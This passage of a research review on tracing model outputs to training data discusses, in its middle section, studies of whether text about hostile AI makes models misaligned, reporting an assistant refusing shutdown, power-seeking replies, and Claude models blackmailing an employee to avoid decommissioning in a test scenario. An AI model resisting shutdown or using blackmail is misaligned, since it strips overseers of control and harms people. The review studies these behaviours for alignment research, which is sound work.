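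*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reports more favorable but mixed results. The researchers trained small models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. When they removed sentences with words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, the model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance, so these sentences had evidently taught it the pattern. They then measured what share of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact they were tracing. The highest share was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars", but it reached only 30% for pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts.

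Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". K-FAC performed best on grammar and TrackStar performed best on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest method. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, so we can't tell from their results how much the rankings would change if they retrained the models.

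## Retraining experiments on texts about misaligned AI

Sindlinger and colleagues could check their influence scores because they had also trained models without the sentences in question. Some researchers regard such retraining as the only real test of where a behavior comes from. Retraining is also well suited to studying dispositions, because researchers can add or remove a whole category of text without choosing a specific phrase or response.

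The best-studied case concerns text about AI. The web contains many stories about computers turning on people, and many articles warning that real computers might do so. A model that trains on this text and is then told it is an AI assistant might behave like the AIs the text describes. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner discussed this possibility in March 2025 under the name self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting a shutdown.

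### The reply about being shut down

Influence functions had already given some support to this idea. Grosse and colleagues studied a reply from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning.

For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short runs of tokens with this reply but had little else in common with it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had become used to "existing" under their own authority. Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to "continue existing". For the model with 52 billion parameters, most of the top passages were science fiction about humanlike machines, many of which wanted to survive. The most influential was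 a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew has to leave. The second was about a man dying of thirst in the desert who meets a snake.

In two other replies, the assistant played an AI that seeks power. For the largest model, nearly all the passages that most influenced these replies were articles about the dangers of advanced AI. For the smallest model, one passage that influenced a plan to make paperclips was just the word "paper" repeated over and over.

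Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of these replies in the data, although one of their searches favored passages with shared wording. They concluded that the assistant was imitating, at an abstract level, fictional AIs and descriptions of AI. They saw no need to assume it was planning, but called their evidence against planning weak, because a planning ability might draw on so many passages that none would rank near the top.

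The ranking was a useful lead, because no phrase search would connect the man in the desert with a chatbot's reply, but it did not test whether the ranked passages caused the reply. The passage that Grosse and colleagues printed for the largest model's paperclip plan had an influence of 0.075, so a second copy would make the plan only about 8% more likely. The scan covered part of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data. It could not show whether an assistant trained without science fiction would have agreed to the shutdown.

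### Training with more or less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment on this question. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed mainly in its content about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of the web corpus DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. A complete run took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000, about an eightieth of the cost of training Olmo 3 32B.

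The researchers trained the baseline model on the unfiltered data. For another model, they used a keyword filter to remove text about AI. The filter dropped any document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. They wanted to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and accepted that they would also lose neutral text. One document they removed was a news report about military ethics that began with a robot for finding land mines.

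Two more models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of all tokens. Existing language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In one set, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option. In the other, the AI takes the aligned option, often after considering the misaligned one and explaining what is wrong with it.

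The researchers then tested every model on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misalignment rate is the share of questions for which the model picks the bad action, averaged over four prompt formats and both orders of the answers.

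Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blogs and podcasts, and the synthetic documents described the same kinds of situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. All models went through the same post-training, with example dialogues and preference data from Olmo 3. In the table, "at the end" means that the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining.

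| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned documents added at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
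| Aligned documents added at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

The aligned documents reduced the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, and most of the difference remained after post-training. The last column shows results for models told only that they were AI assistants. When the prompt also called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the baseline and 9% for the model with aligned documents throughout. Further training on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions did not undo the effect. Training on the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

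The filtered model is more informative about whether existing text about AI does harm, because it is the only one with real web text removed and no synthetic documents added. Its misalignment rate was 14 points below the baseline on the article questions and 18 points below on the textbook questions. This supports the hypothesis, but the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so we can't separate the effect of text about killer robots from that of business news about OpenAI.

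Part of the gap may also come from the models' preference for answers in a particular position. The test presents the answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer gets a misalignment rate of exactly 50%, and any weaker position preference pulls the rate toward 50%. The baseline had the strongest such preference. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition, so nobody knows how much the rates would change with a different random seed.

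The results for misaligned documents only partly fit the hypothesis. When these documents were spread throughout training, they raised the misalignment rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the baseline, at 27% compared with 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. When the documents came at the end of training, the effect was much larger, and the post-trained model remained somewhat worse than the baseline. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

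Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the timing more strictly. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some models trained on these comments from the beginning, and others trained on the same comments only at the end. Early comments reduced risky choices in dilemmas involving AI more than late comments did, by about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters trained on five times as much text. Late comments were at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The comments express values instead of telling stories about AI, so the experiment doesn't test the science fiction hypothesis, but it is further evidence that the same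 text can have different effects at different stages of training.

### Did the documents teach the test?

The fall from 45% to 9% may be due to the aligned documents' resemblance to the test. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 of these documents for each article question, so a model could have learned which answer fits this kind of scenario without becoming better behaved more generally.

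Tice and colleagues accept that the resemblance may be the main reason for the effect. They also tried less similar text, including public-domain novels rewritten with a good AI character, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories were much less effective. They note that most of a novel's tokens describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

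Their best reply to the objection is that the rate fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar risks, so the textbook questions are only a partial check. Personality tests are a more distant check. The base model trained on aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but its scores on the five standard personality traits hardly changed, and post-training removed most of the personality differences between the models. All the models also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, whatever their pretraining data.

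The right answers are also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 picked the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions are valid. The result also means a model can do well just by knowing what people expect a good AI to answer.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a more demanding test of the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

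On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In most of the chat tests, however, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. One exception was a blackmail scenario, in which the model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents. In tests where the models had to act, such as impossible programming tasks that test whether they cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

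OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment a more salient topic for the model, which could help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. That might also explain why documents about misaligned AI led to a better post-trained model in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI used only about a sixteenth as much synthetic text as that experiment, so using more might have had a larger effect. So far, there is good evidence that such documents change a model's answers to similar questions, but little evidence that they change its behavior in unfamiliar situations.

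### Stories and Claude's blackmail

Anthropic got better results from stories. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to explain why Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test the company published in 2025. In the test, the model handles email for a fictional organization and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that models blackmailed the employee in up to 96% of trials, and that Claude Opus 4 did so most often. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, so these rates don't describe normal use.

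Kutasov and colleagues considered three hypotheses. The safety part of post-training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior. Other parts, such as capabilities training, might have taught the model something that generalized badly. Or post-training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

They mainly blame the gap in what safety training covered. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the blackmail test involves using tools. In a smaller version of the post-training process, misalignment fell slightly and then leveled off. It should have increased if post-training had been teaching the model to misbehave.

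Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied only the AI's name. The model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had one of several names chosen at random, although the misalignment rate was still quite high. They conclude that the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story, and that under another name it drifted away from the Claude character that safety training had shaped.

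To change the model's expectations about other AIs, they generated new stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was written to resemble the test. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Tice and colleagues had used almost 400 times as much synthetic text. The model's misalignment rate was significantly lower than that of a model trained on the transcripts but not the stories.

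The best-known result, a drop in the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, comes from a larger experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about the constitution with many positive stories. The drop is therefore not the effect of the 14 million tokens, nor of stories alone. In a related experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

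It is unclear why fiction worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models are more capable, and many of its stories describe the reasons behind a character's decisions. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

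### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues also write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic went further in a post on X, saying it believed that "the original source of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*). Headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) left out that this was a belief.

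The experiments show that new text changes the behavior. New text could do this whatever originally caused the behavior, so the experiments don't show that the old text was the cause.

Anthropic's other results show that a successful remedy does not necessarily reveal the cause of misalignment, since several remedies worked and each would suggest a different cause. Training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test lowered the average misalignment rate across three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Training on just 3 million tokens of dialogues in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma worked about as well. Adding tools to the safety exercises used in reinforcement learning also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

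The effect of the name is ambiguous for the same reason. It is consistent with the model having learned from science fiction how an AI with another name behaves, but it would also occur if safety training had merely attached good behavior to the name Claude, wherever the bad behavior came from. The model might have learned about blackmail from thrillers and news reports about people, or worked out that blackmail would serve its goal. In one transcript, a model reasons that its primary goal is to serve American interests, that it could no longer do so after being decommissioned, and that it therefore has to act. An assistant's wish to survive could also come partly from stories about human beings, such as the one about the man in the desert.

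The science fiction explanation is a plausible hypothesis. A direct test would be to remove the old science fiction, pretrain the model again and repeat the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment, no influence scores and no search of Claude's pretraining data. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues is the closest substitute, but it is too weak for tests that involve using tools, and its training data was missing much more than fiction.

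### What an n-gram index could add

An index could help researchers design the missing experiment, though it can't replace it. They would first need to know how common the suspected text is. The 9.3% that the filter flagged in DCLM is a poor estimate of how much text is about hostile AI, because the most frequent triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". Researchers could use an index to count each term separately and read a sample of the matches before deciding what to remove.

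The filter has 128 words for intelligent beings and 336 negative or threatening words that count only when combined with one of those 128, which makes 43,008 pairs. Infini-gram takes under 200 milliseconds for a combined search, so checking every pair would take less than two and a half hours. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so covering different capitalizations would take longer. An index of 500 billion tokens would take up about 3.5 TB. The public infini-gram mini service already covers DCLM-baseline, so anyone can count "Skynet" there, but it is impractical for searching for two words together.

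The same searches would produce lists of documents to delete. Researchers could remove only stories about hostile AI from one corpus, only warnings about AI risk from another and only neutral technology news from a third. They would replace the deleted documents with other text to keep the corpora the same size, then train a model on each. If only the first model became less misaligned, the science fiction explanation would be much stronger. Three runs at the price Tice and colleagues give would cost about $105,000.

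The searches would still miss a story about a nameless machine if it used none of the listed words. They would also leave in human survival stories like the one about the desert. A list of keywords can't distinguish an author's admiration for the robot from fear of it. Someone would have to read samples of both the deleted and the remaining text.

Researchers could also use an index to check whether a model has trained on descriptions of the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues could rule this out by date, because they used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario. That reasoning will not work for newer models, because the scenario and news coverage of it are now on the web.

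Outsiders can't do any of this for Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its pretraining data. Counts from Common Crawl would be a poor substitute, especially since much science fiction is in books. Anthropic could search its own data and publish the counts without releasing the text.

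## Do text matching and influence functions pick the same documents?

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data in seconds, whereas scoring all of it with influence functions would take years for a single prompt. Influence functions are needed only if they pick different documents from OLMoTrace. In that case, which list a researcher should trust depends on what they want to use it for.

### Stating a fact and moving a prediction

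The disagreement was already clear in 2024, when Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar, their influence method, with BM25, the standard search score based on shared words. They gave their 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 factual statements to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each statement, they used both methods to rank all 365 million passages in the model's training corpus. A separate language model then judged whether each method's top ten passages stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one extra step on each of these passages and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

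| | BM25 | TrackStar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the right answer | 0.83% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but much worse at finding text that changes the model's prediction. The same was true in a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, where the researchers already knew which sentences stated the fact. Even those sentences raised the probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the ones TrackStar chose.

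One reason is that a model can use other text to guess an answer. For the question of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema's native language, TrackStar's top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which could give the model some help. In the full corpus, 62% of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the answer. A passage that mentions "Dutch" or "New York" may make that answer more likely in general. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was formed, which advertised a podcast about comics.

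The extra-step test favors TrackStar, though, because it measures almost the same thing that influence scores estimate, which is how a little more training on a document would change the finished model. If the model can already recall a fact, more training on a passage that states it has little effect, even if the model originally learned the fact from that passage. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the most common facts. Their results are good evidence that BM25 is better at finding statements of fact, but weaker evidence that the model learned its answers from TrackStar's passages.

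### How much the rankings overlap

In June 2026, Anders and colleagues measured the overlap without deciding in advance which documents were correct. They had six small models complete 100 prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually". They then ranked 100,000 web documents, each cut to 300 tokens, with both BM25 and EK-FAC, the influence method that keeps the most information about curvature.

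For the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the two top-100 lists shared an average of 11 documents, about 110 times the 0.1 expected from unrelated rankings. Most of the documents on each list were still different. The results for the other five models were similar.

The overlap varied widely around the average, from nearly complete for some prompts to zero for others. The top three documents were almost the same for "Renewable energy sources include", but the two lists had nothing in common for "If you look closely, you will notice". This is probably because an answer about renewable energy contains distinctive words that also appear in the documents a model would learn from, whereas the second prompt could continue in any direction.

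Some of the disagreement comes from BM25's errors. For a prompt about opening a locked door, its third result was a document about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, which EK-FAC ranked 9,772nd. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from errors in the influence estimates. When the researchers replaced EK-FAC with plain gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, the overlap with BM25 fell from 11% to 1%, so the better influence estimate agreed more with BM25.

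Anders and colleagues also found that word overlap predicts influence somewhat better than influence predicts word overlap. Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, while 28% of the top 100 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000. Chance would give 1% in both cases.

Two details of the experiment make the numbers harder to interpret. The researchers ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so the list could include documents that made the response less likely. They also took all the documents from DCLM, an open web corpus, and do not say whether each model had trained on them. Many were probably in OLMo 2's training data, which draws heavily on DCLM. Outsiders cannot check this for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, because their developers do not publish the data. If a model did not train on a document, that document cannot be a source of the response,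 and its influence score describes the effect that adding it to the training data would have.

### Matching first, influence second

Anders and colleagues recommend using text matching to choose a few candidate documents and then ranking only those by influence, because matching is fast and computing influence is slow. They tested parts of this plan. For each prompt, they mixed one method's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and checked how well the other method's scores separated the two groups. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a document from the top 100 scores higher than a random one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

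Influence functions separated BM25's top documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83. The researchers take this as support for the plan, but it shows only that the influence step would give many of its candidates high scores. The matching step could still remove influential documents before the influence step can score them. BM25 separated the most influential documents from random ones with an AUC of just 0.63, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a considerable portion of them.

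The last column of the table below estimates how long the influence step would take for one prompt and all the training documents of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, at the speed they measured with the one-billion-parameter model.

| Share of documents that BM25 keeps | Most influential 100 documents that survive | Time for one prompt on 16 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 28 | 13 days |
| 20% | about 65 | 9 months |
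| 100% | 100 | 3.6 years |

A filter strict enough to make the job practical would lose most of the documents it was meant to find. Nobody knows whether the percentages would be the same for billions of documents. A larger corpus contains more near-copies of any response, which could make the two lists more similar. But it also contains more documents that express the same content in other words.

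The experiment tested BM25 but not infini-gram, which was left for future work. OLMoTrace, however, uses exact matching to find documents and BM25 only to rank them. A document can get a fairly high BM25 score by sharing scattered words with the response, whereas OLMoTrace requires an unbroken run of identical words. Its filter is therefore stricter in this respect and could miss even more of the influential documents.

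Combining the methods makes more sense for the narrower question of which matching documents had the highest estimated influence. OLMoTrace retrieves at most 230 snippets for a response of average length. At the measured speed, a one-billion-parameter model could score 230 documents in about eight seconds, once the researchers have estimated the curvature. A 32-billion-parameter model might take four or five minutes. The results would still leave out influential documents with different wording.

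### Corpora with a known answer

Because overlap doesn't show which list is better, researchers need a corpus in which they know what taught the model a particular skill. Sindlinger and colleagues knew this because they had trained models with and without the sentences that contained a certain pattern or fact. They ran BM25 and three influence methods on samples of about five million sentences. The table gives the accuracy of the two models and the share of each method's top ten sentences that contained the pattern or fact.

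| Pattern or fact | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Best influence method | BM25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 51% | lower |
| "There are few cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% | lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | 59% | 45% | 50% | about the same |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 19% | 15% | 35% | lower |
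| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% | lower |

BM25 got a perfect score for pronouns such as "himself", but the test made this almost inevitable. The researchers scored each training sentence against a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and an incorrect one, "The boy hurt herself", then ranked the training sentences by the difference between the two scores. Since the two test sentences share every other word, BM25 was in effect searching for "himself". The researchers had also used a list of such pronouns to decide which training sentences contained the pattern, so any sentence with "himself" counted as a correct match.

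The same procedure made BM25 worse on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 returned sentences about France, whether or not they mentioned Paris. It did substantially better when the researchers ranked sentences by their score for the correct statement alone. In the pair "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore", only "not" differs, which would lead BM25 to sentences with "not" instead of "anymore". Whether BM25 wins or loses in this study therefore depends largely on which word differs between the two sentences.

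The results for facts raise a more basic problem. If a model can usually get a fact right without the sentences that state it, those sentences are a doubtful standard for judging an attribution method. The Wikipedia model originally got 659 of the facts that its corpus covered well enough right. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of one of these facts, such as Paris and France. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. The retrained model still got 398 of the 659 facts right, or 60%. Some mentions may have escaped the filter under unusual names, and general patterns can be enough to produce some correct answers.

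The influence scores for facts fit this result. Of the ten sentences that K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC) ranked as most influential for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. By the standard in the table, most of these sentences are errors, but the model might have used them.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

Before these results, studies had disagreed for years about whether BM25 beat the influence methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the benchmarks differed in several ways at once, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement. They built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time.

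The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. Only the documents about f2 could have taught the model this, so the correct sources were known. They varied how many documents taught each fact, from 1 to 50. In some versions they added distractors, documents worded like the test question but about an irrelevant function. They measured recall, the share of the correct documents that a method ranked at the top.

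With one document per fact, TRAK, a common gradient method, had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 documents per fact, its recall fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also hurt EK-FAC. BM25 did well throughout because it benefits when the question contains a rare word that points to the source, and a name like f2 appears in all the right documents and few others. The same influence method can do very well or fail depending on how often the corpus repeats a fact. Real pretraining data repeats common facts thousands of times, which is the harder case for influence functions.

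Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score a document. Usually only a few tokens in a document contain the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The standard training loss makes this worse. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient for that token is

gradient of the standard loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

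where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). A model that has learned a fact well predicts its key token with high confidence. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, while a token that the model finds hard to predict, with p = 0.2, has a factor of 0.8. An incidental word can thus count 80 times as much as the word that states the fact.

The remedy is to use the negative log-odds as the loss, which removes the factor, and to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the recall of gradient similarity from 0.01 to 1.00. Averaged over all tests, the gains for six influence methods ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

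The new loss also helped on an older benchmark that the researchers had not designed. For this benchmark, they removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means the method found documents the model needed. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the ten-token average together increased it from 30% to 46%.

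These experiments used fine-tuned models and one-token answers, so the gains may be smaller for pretraining and long responses. Chang and colleagues had also tried log-odds and found that the standard loss worked better, possibly because they applied the correction to whole passages instead of single tokens. But the 11% overlap and the recovery rates in the grammar table come from the standard loss, and nobody has repeated those comparisons with the improved scores.

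Benchmarks also disagree about what makes a document relevant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a document as relevant if the model does worse without it, even if the document does not contain the pattern being tested. The researchers trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained the model. For comparison, they did the same with the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest and with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

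Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy for all 15 patterns, by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random ones. Removing the sentences BM25 retrieved left accuracy within two points of the original for 11 of the patterns. The clearest exception was the pattern for questions such as "Should I ever join?", where accuracy fell from 31% to 23% without the BM25 sentences and to 4% without the influential ones.

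One of the 15 tests uses pronouns such as "themselves" and comes from the same set of sentence pairs on which BM25 had scored 100% for Sindlinger and colleagues. Here the result was reversed, with accuracy falling from 59% to 34% without the influential sentences but reaching 61% without the ones BM25 picked. The two studies also classified sentences differently. Dai and colleagues removed "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as an influential sentence, but did not count it as an example of the pattern because their definition also required a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch". The sentence would be a direct hit if the only criterion were a list of pronouns.

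The comparison put BM25 at some disadvantage. Its query combined all the words from the correct and incorrect test sentences, including words like "patients" and "couch", with no information about which sentence was right, while the influence scores were based on that distinction. A better query might have found more useful sentences. Still, because it used 270 retrained models, the comparison is the most direct evidence so far that influence functions can find text that a model depends on and that a word search misses.

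Text matching is the better method for showing that a claim or phrase was in the training data, while influence scores are the better starting point for deciding what to remove, provided that retraining confirms them.

It is unclear whether text matching and influence functions pick more similar documents as models grow. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer. But Grosse and colleagues found that, for an assistant's longer replies, the influential passages shared fewer words with the reply when the model was larger. Both findings could be right if larger models learn facts from passages that state them plainly, and learn how to behave from text that shares few words with their replies. The overlap study cannot settle this because its six models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

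## What a match shows and what a missing match does not

A model may produce a phrase that appears in its training data without having got it there, so a researcher judging a match needs to know how often text that copied nothing would also match. A search can also miss copies, so before concluding from a missing match that the model came up with the phrase, the researcher needs to know which kinds of copies the search overlooks.

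### How much new writing matches

OLMoTrace fills its quota of highlights for any text, so it would highlight parts of a newspaper column written this morning. Liu and colleagues measured this kind of overlap when they tested infini-gram. They took 50 documents from each domain of the Pile's validation set, cut them to 1,024 tokens, and compared them with the Pile's training set. They had first removed training documents that shared too many n-grams with the test documents, which left 360 billion training tokens.

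In the test documents, the effective n (the length of the longest matching context plus one token) had a median of 7 and a mean of 9.1, so at a typical point in new human writing, the last six tokens already appear in sequence somewhere in the Pile.

In a larger corpus the matches are longer, but only slightly. A rule of thumb from information theory is

typical match length ≈ log₂ N / h

where N is the number of tokens in the corpus and h is the average information per token, in bits. A mean match of 8.1 tokens in 360 billion implies that h is about 4.7. With the same h, the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 32B Instruct would give matches of about 8.9 tokens. OLMoTrace's highlighted spans are not much longer, at 10.4 tokens on average, so a ten-token highlight is weak evidence of copying.

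Longer matches are more informative. Liu and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model gave the actual next token a probability above one half for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. When the effective n was at least 16, the ∞-gram model's figure was above 75%. Many continuations are still plausible after six familiar tokens, but after 15 most writers continue just as the corpus does, probably because they are quoting something or repeating a standard text. It is reasonable to start suspecting a common source at about 16 tokens, although there is no sharp threshold.

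Even a long match doesn't identify the source. The people who wrote the test documents had not learned to write from the Pile, so if a document matched it for 20 tokens, both texts had probably taken the words from the same speech or software license. Unlike those writers, a model has trained on the matching document, but it may also have seen the same words elsewhere.

Token counts can also make a match look more informative than it is. Infini-gram was good at completing long words and names, such as "hippopotamus" and "Trinity College", because their first tokens almost determine the rest. OLMoTrace's ranking treats tokens as independent, so a long, rare name can rank as highly distinctive even though most of its tokens were predictable once it had begun.

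A good control for any tracing result would be to trace human text on the same topic, written after the model's training data ends. The published tests of OLMoTrace did not include this comparison. The human text would probably match the training data about as much as a typical model response does. Liu and colleagues found that when Llama 2 70B generated text by nucleus sampling, a common method that draws at random from the more likely tokens, its match lengths were similar to those of human text. The matches were longer when the model always picked the most likely token.

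Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tested when reproducing a passage is evidence of memorization. They gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and checked whether it continued each one exactly. As a control, they did the same with 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024, after the model's cutoff.

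| Length of continuation | Exact continuations, training passages | False-positive rate set by the control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at ten tokens, and hardly any at 50, is the model correctly guessing text it has never seen. The 0.04% at 50 tokens comes from a single control passage, which turned out to overlap with the training data.

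Cooper and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version to repeat 50-token passages word for word. It correctly repeated 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. The words came from the prompt, so a match with the training data would not show that the model had memorized them. The same is true of an OLMoTrace highlight on a phrase the user typed first.

### Phrases with thousands of sources

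When a phrase occurs thousands of times in the pretraining text, no single document explains why a model produces it, but a researcher can still check what kinds of text contain it. If half of the occurrences are in pasted chatbot conversations and almost none are in news articles, that narrows down the explanation.

The ten snippets that OLMoTrace shows are too few to estimate what share of the occurrences are pasted conversations. If five of them are, the true share could be from about 20% to 80%. A random sample of 400 occurrences from infini-gram would narrow the uncertainty to about five percentage points either way. Many of the occurrences may be copies of one page, so the researcher should remove near-duplicates before counting. The result would still describe only the corpus, and the model may have learned more from one kind of text than from another.

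### Completing text that is not in the corpus

The most direct test of the second conclusion is to remove a passage from the training data and see whether a new model can still produce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this for more than 100,000 passages at once. (Their lead researcher is Ken Liu, not the Jiacheng Liu who led infini-gram and OLMoTrace.)

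The researchers trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers removed these 50-token passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

They repeated the experiment with stricter and stricter filters. The weakest filter deleted only complete copies of a passage. The others deleted any 50-token stretch of the corpus that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages.

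| Shared run that triggers removal | Training text removed | Passages the new model still completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens (complete copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
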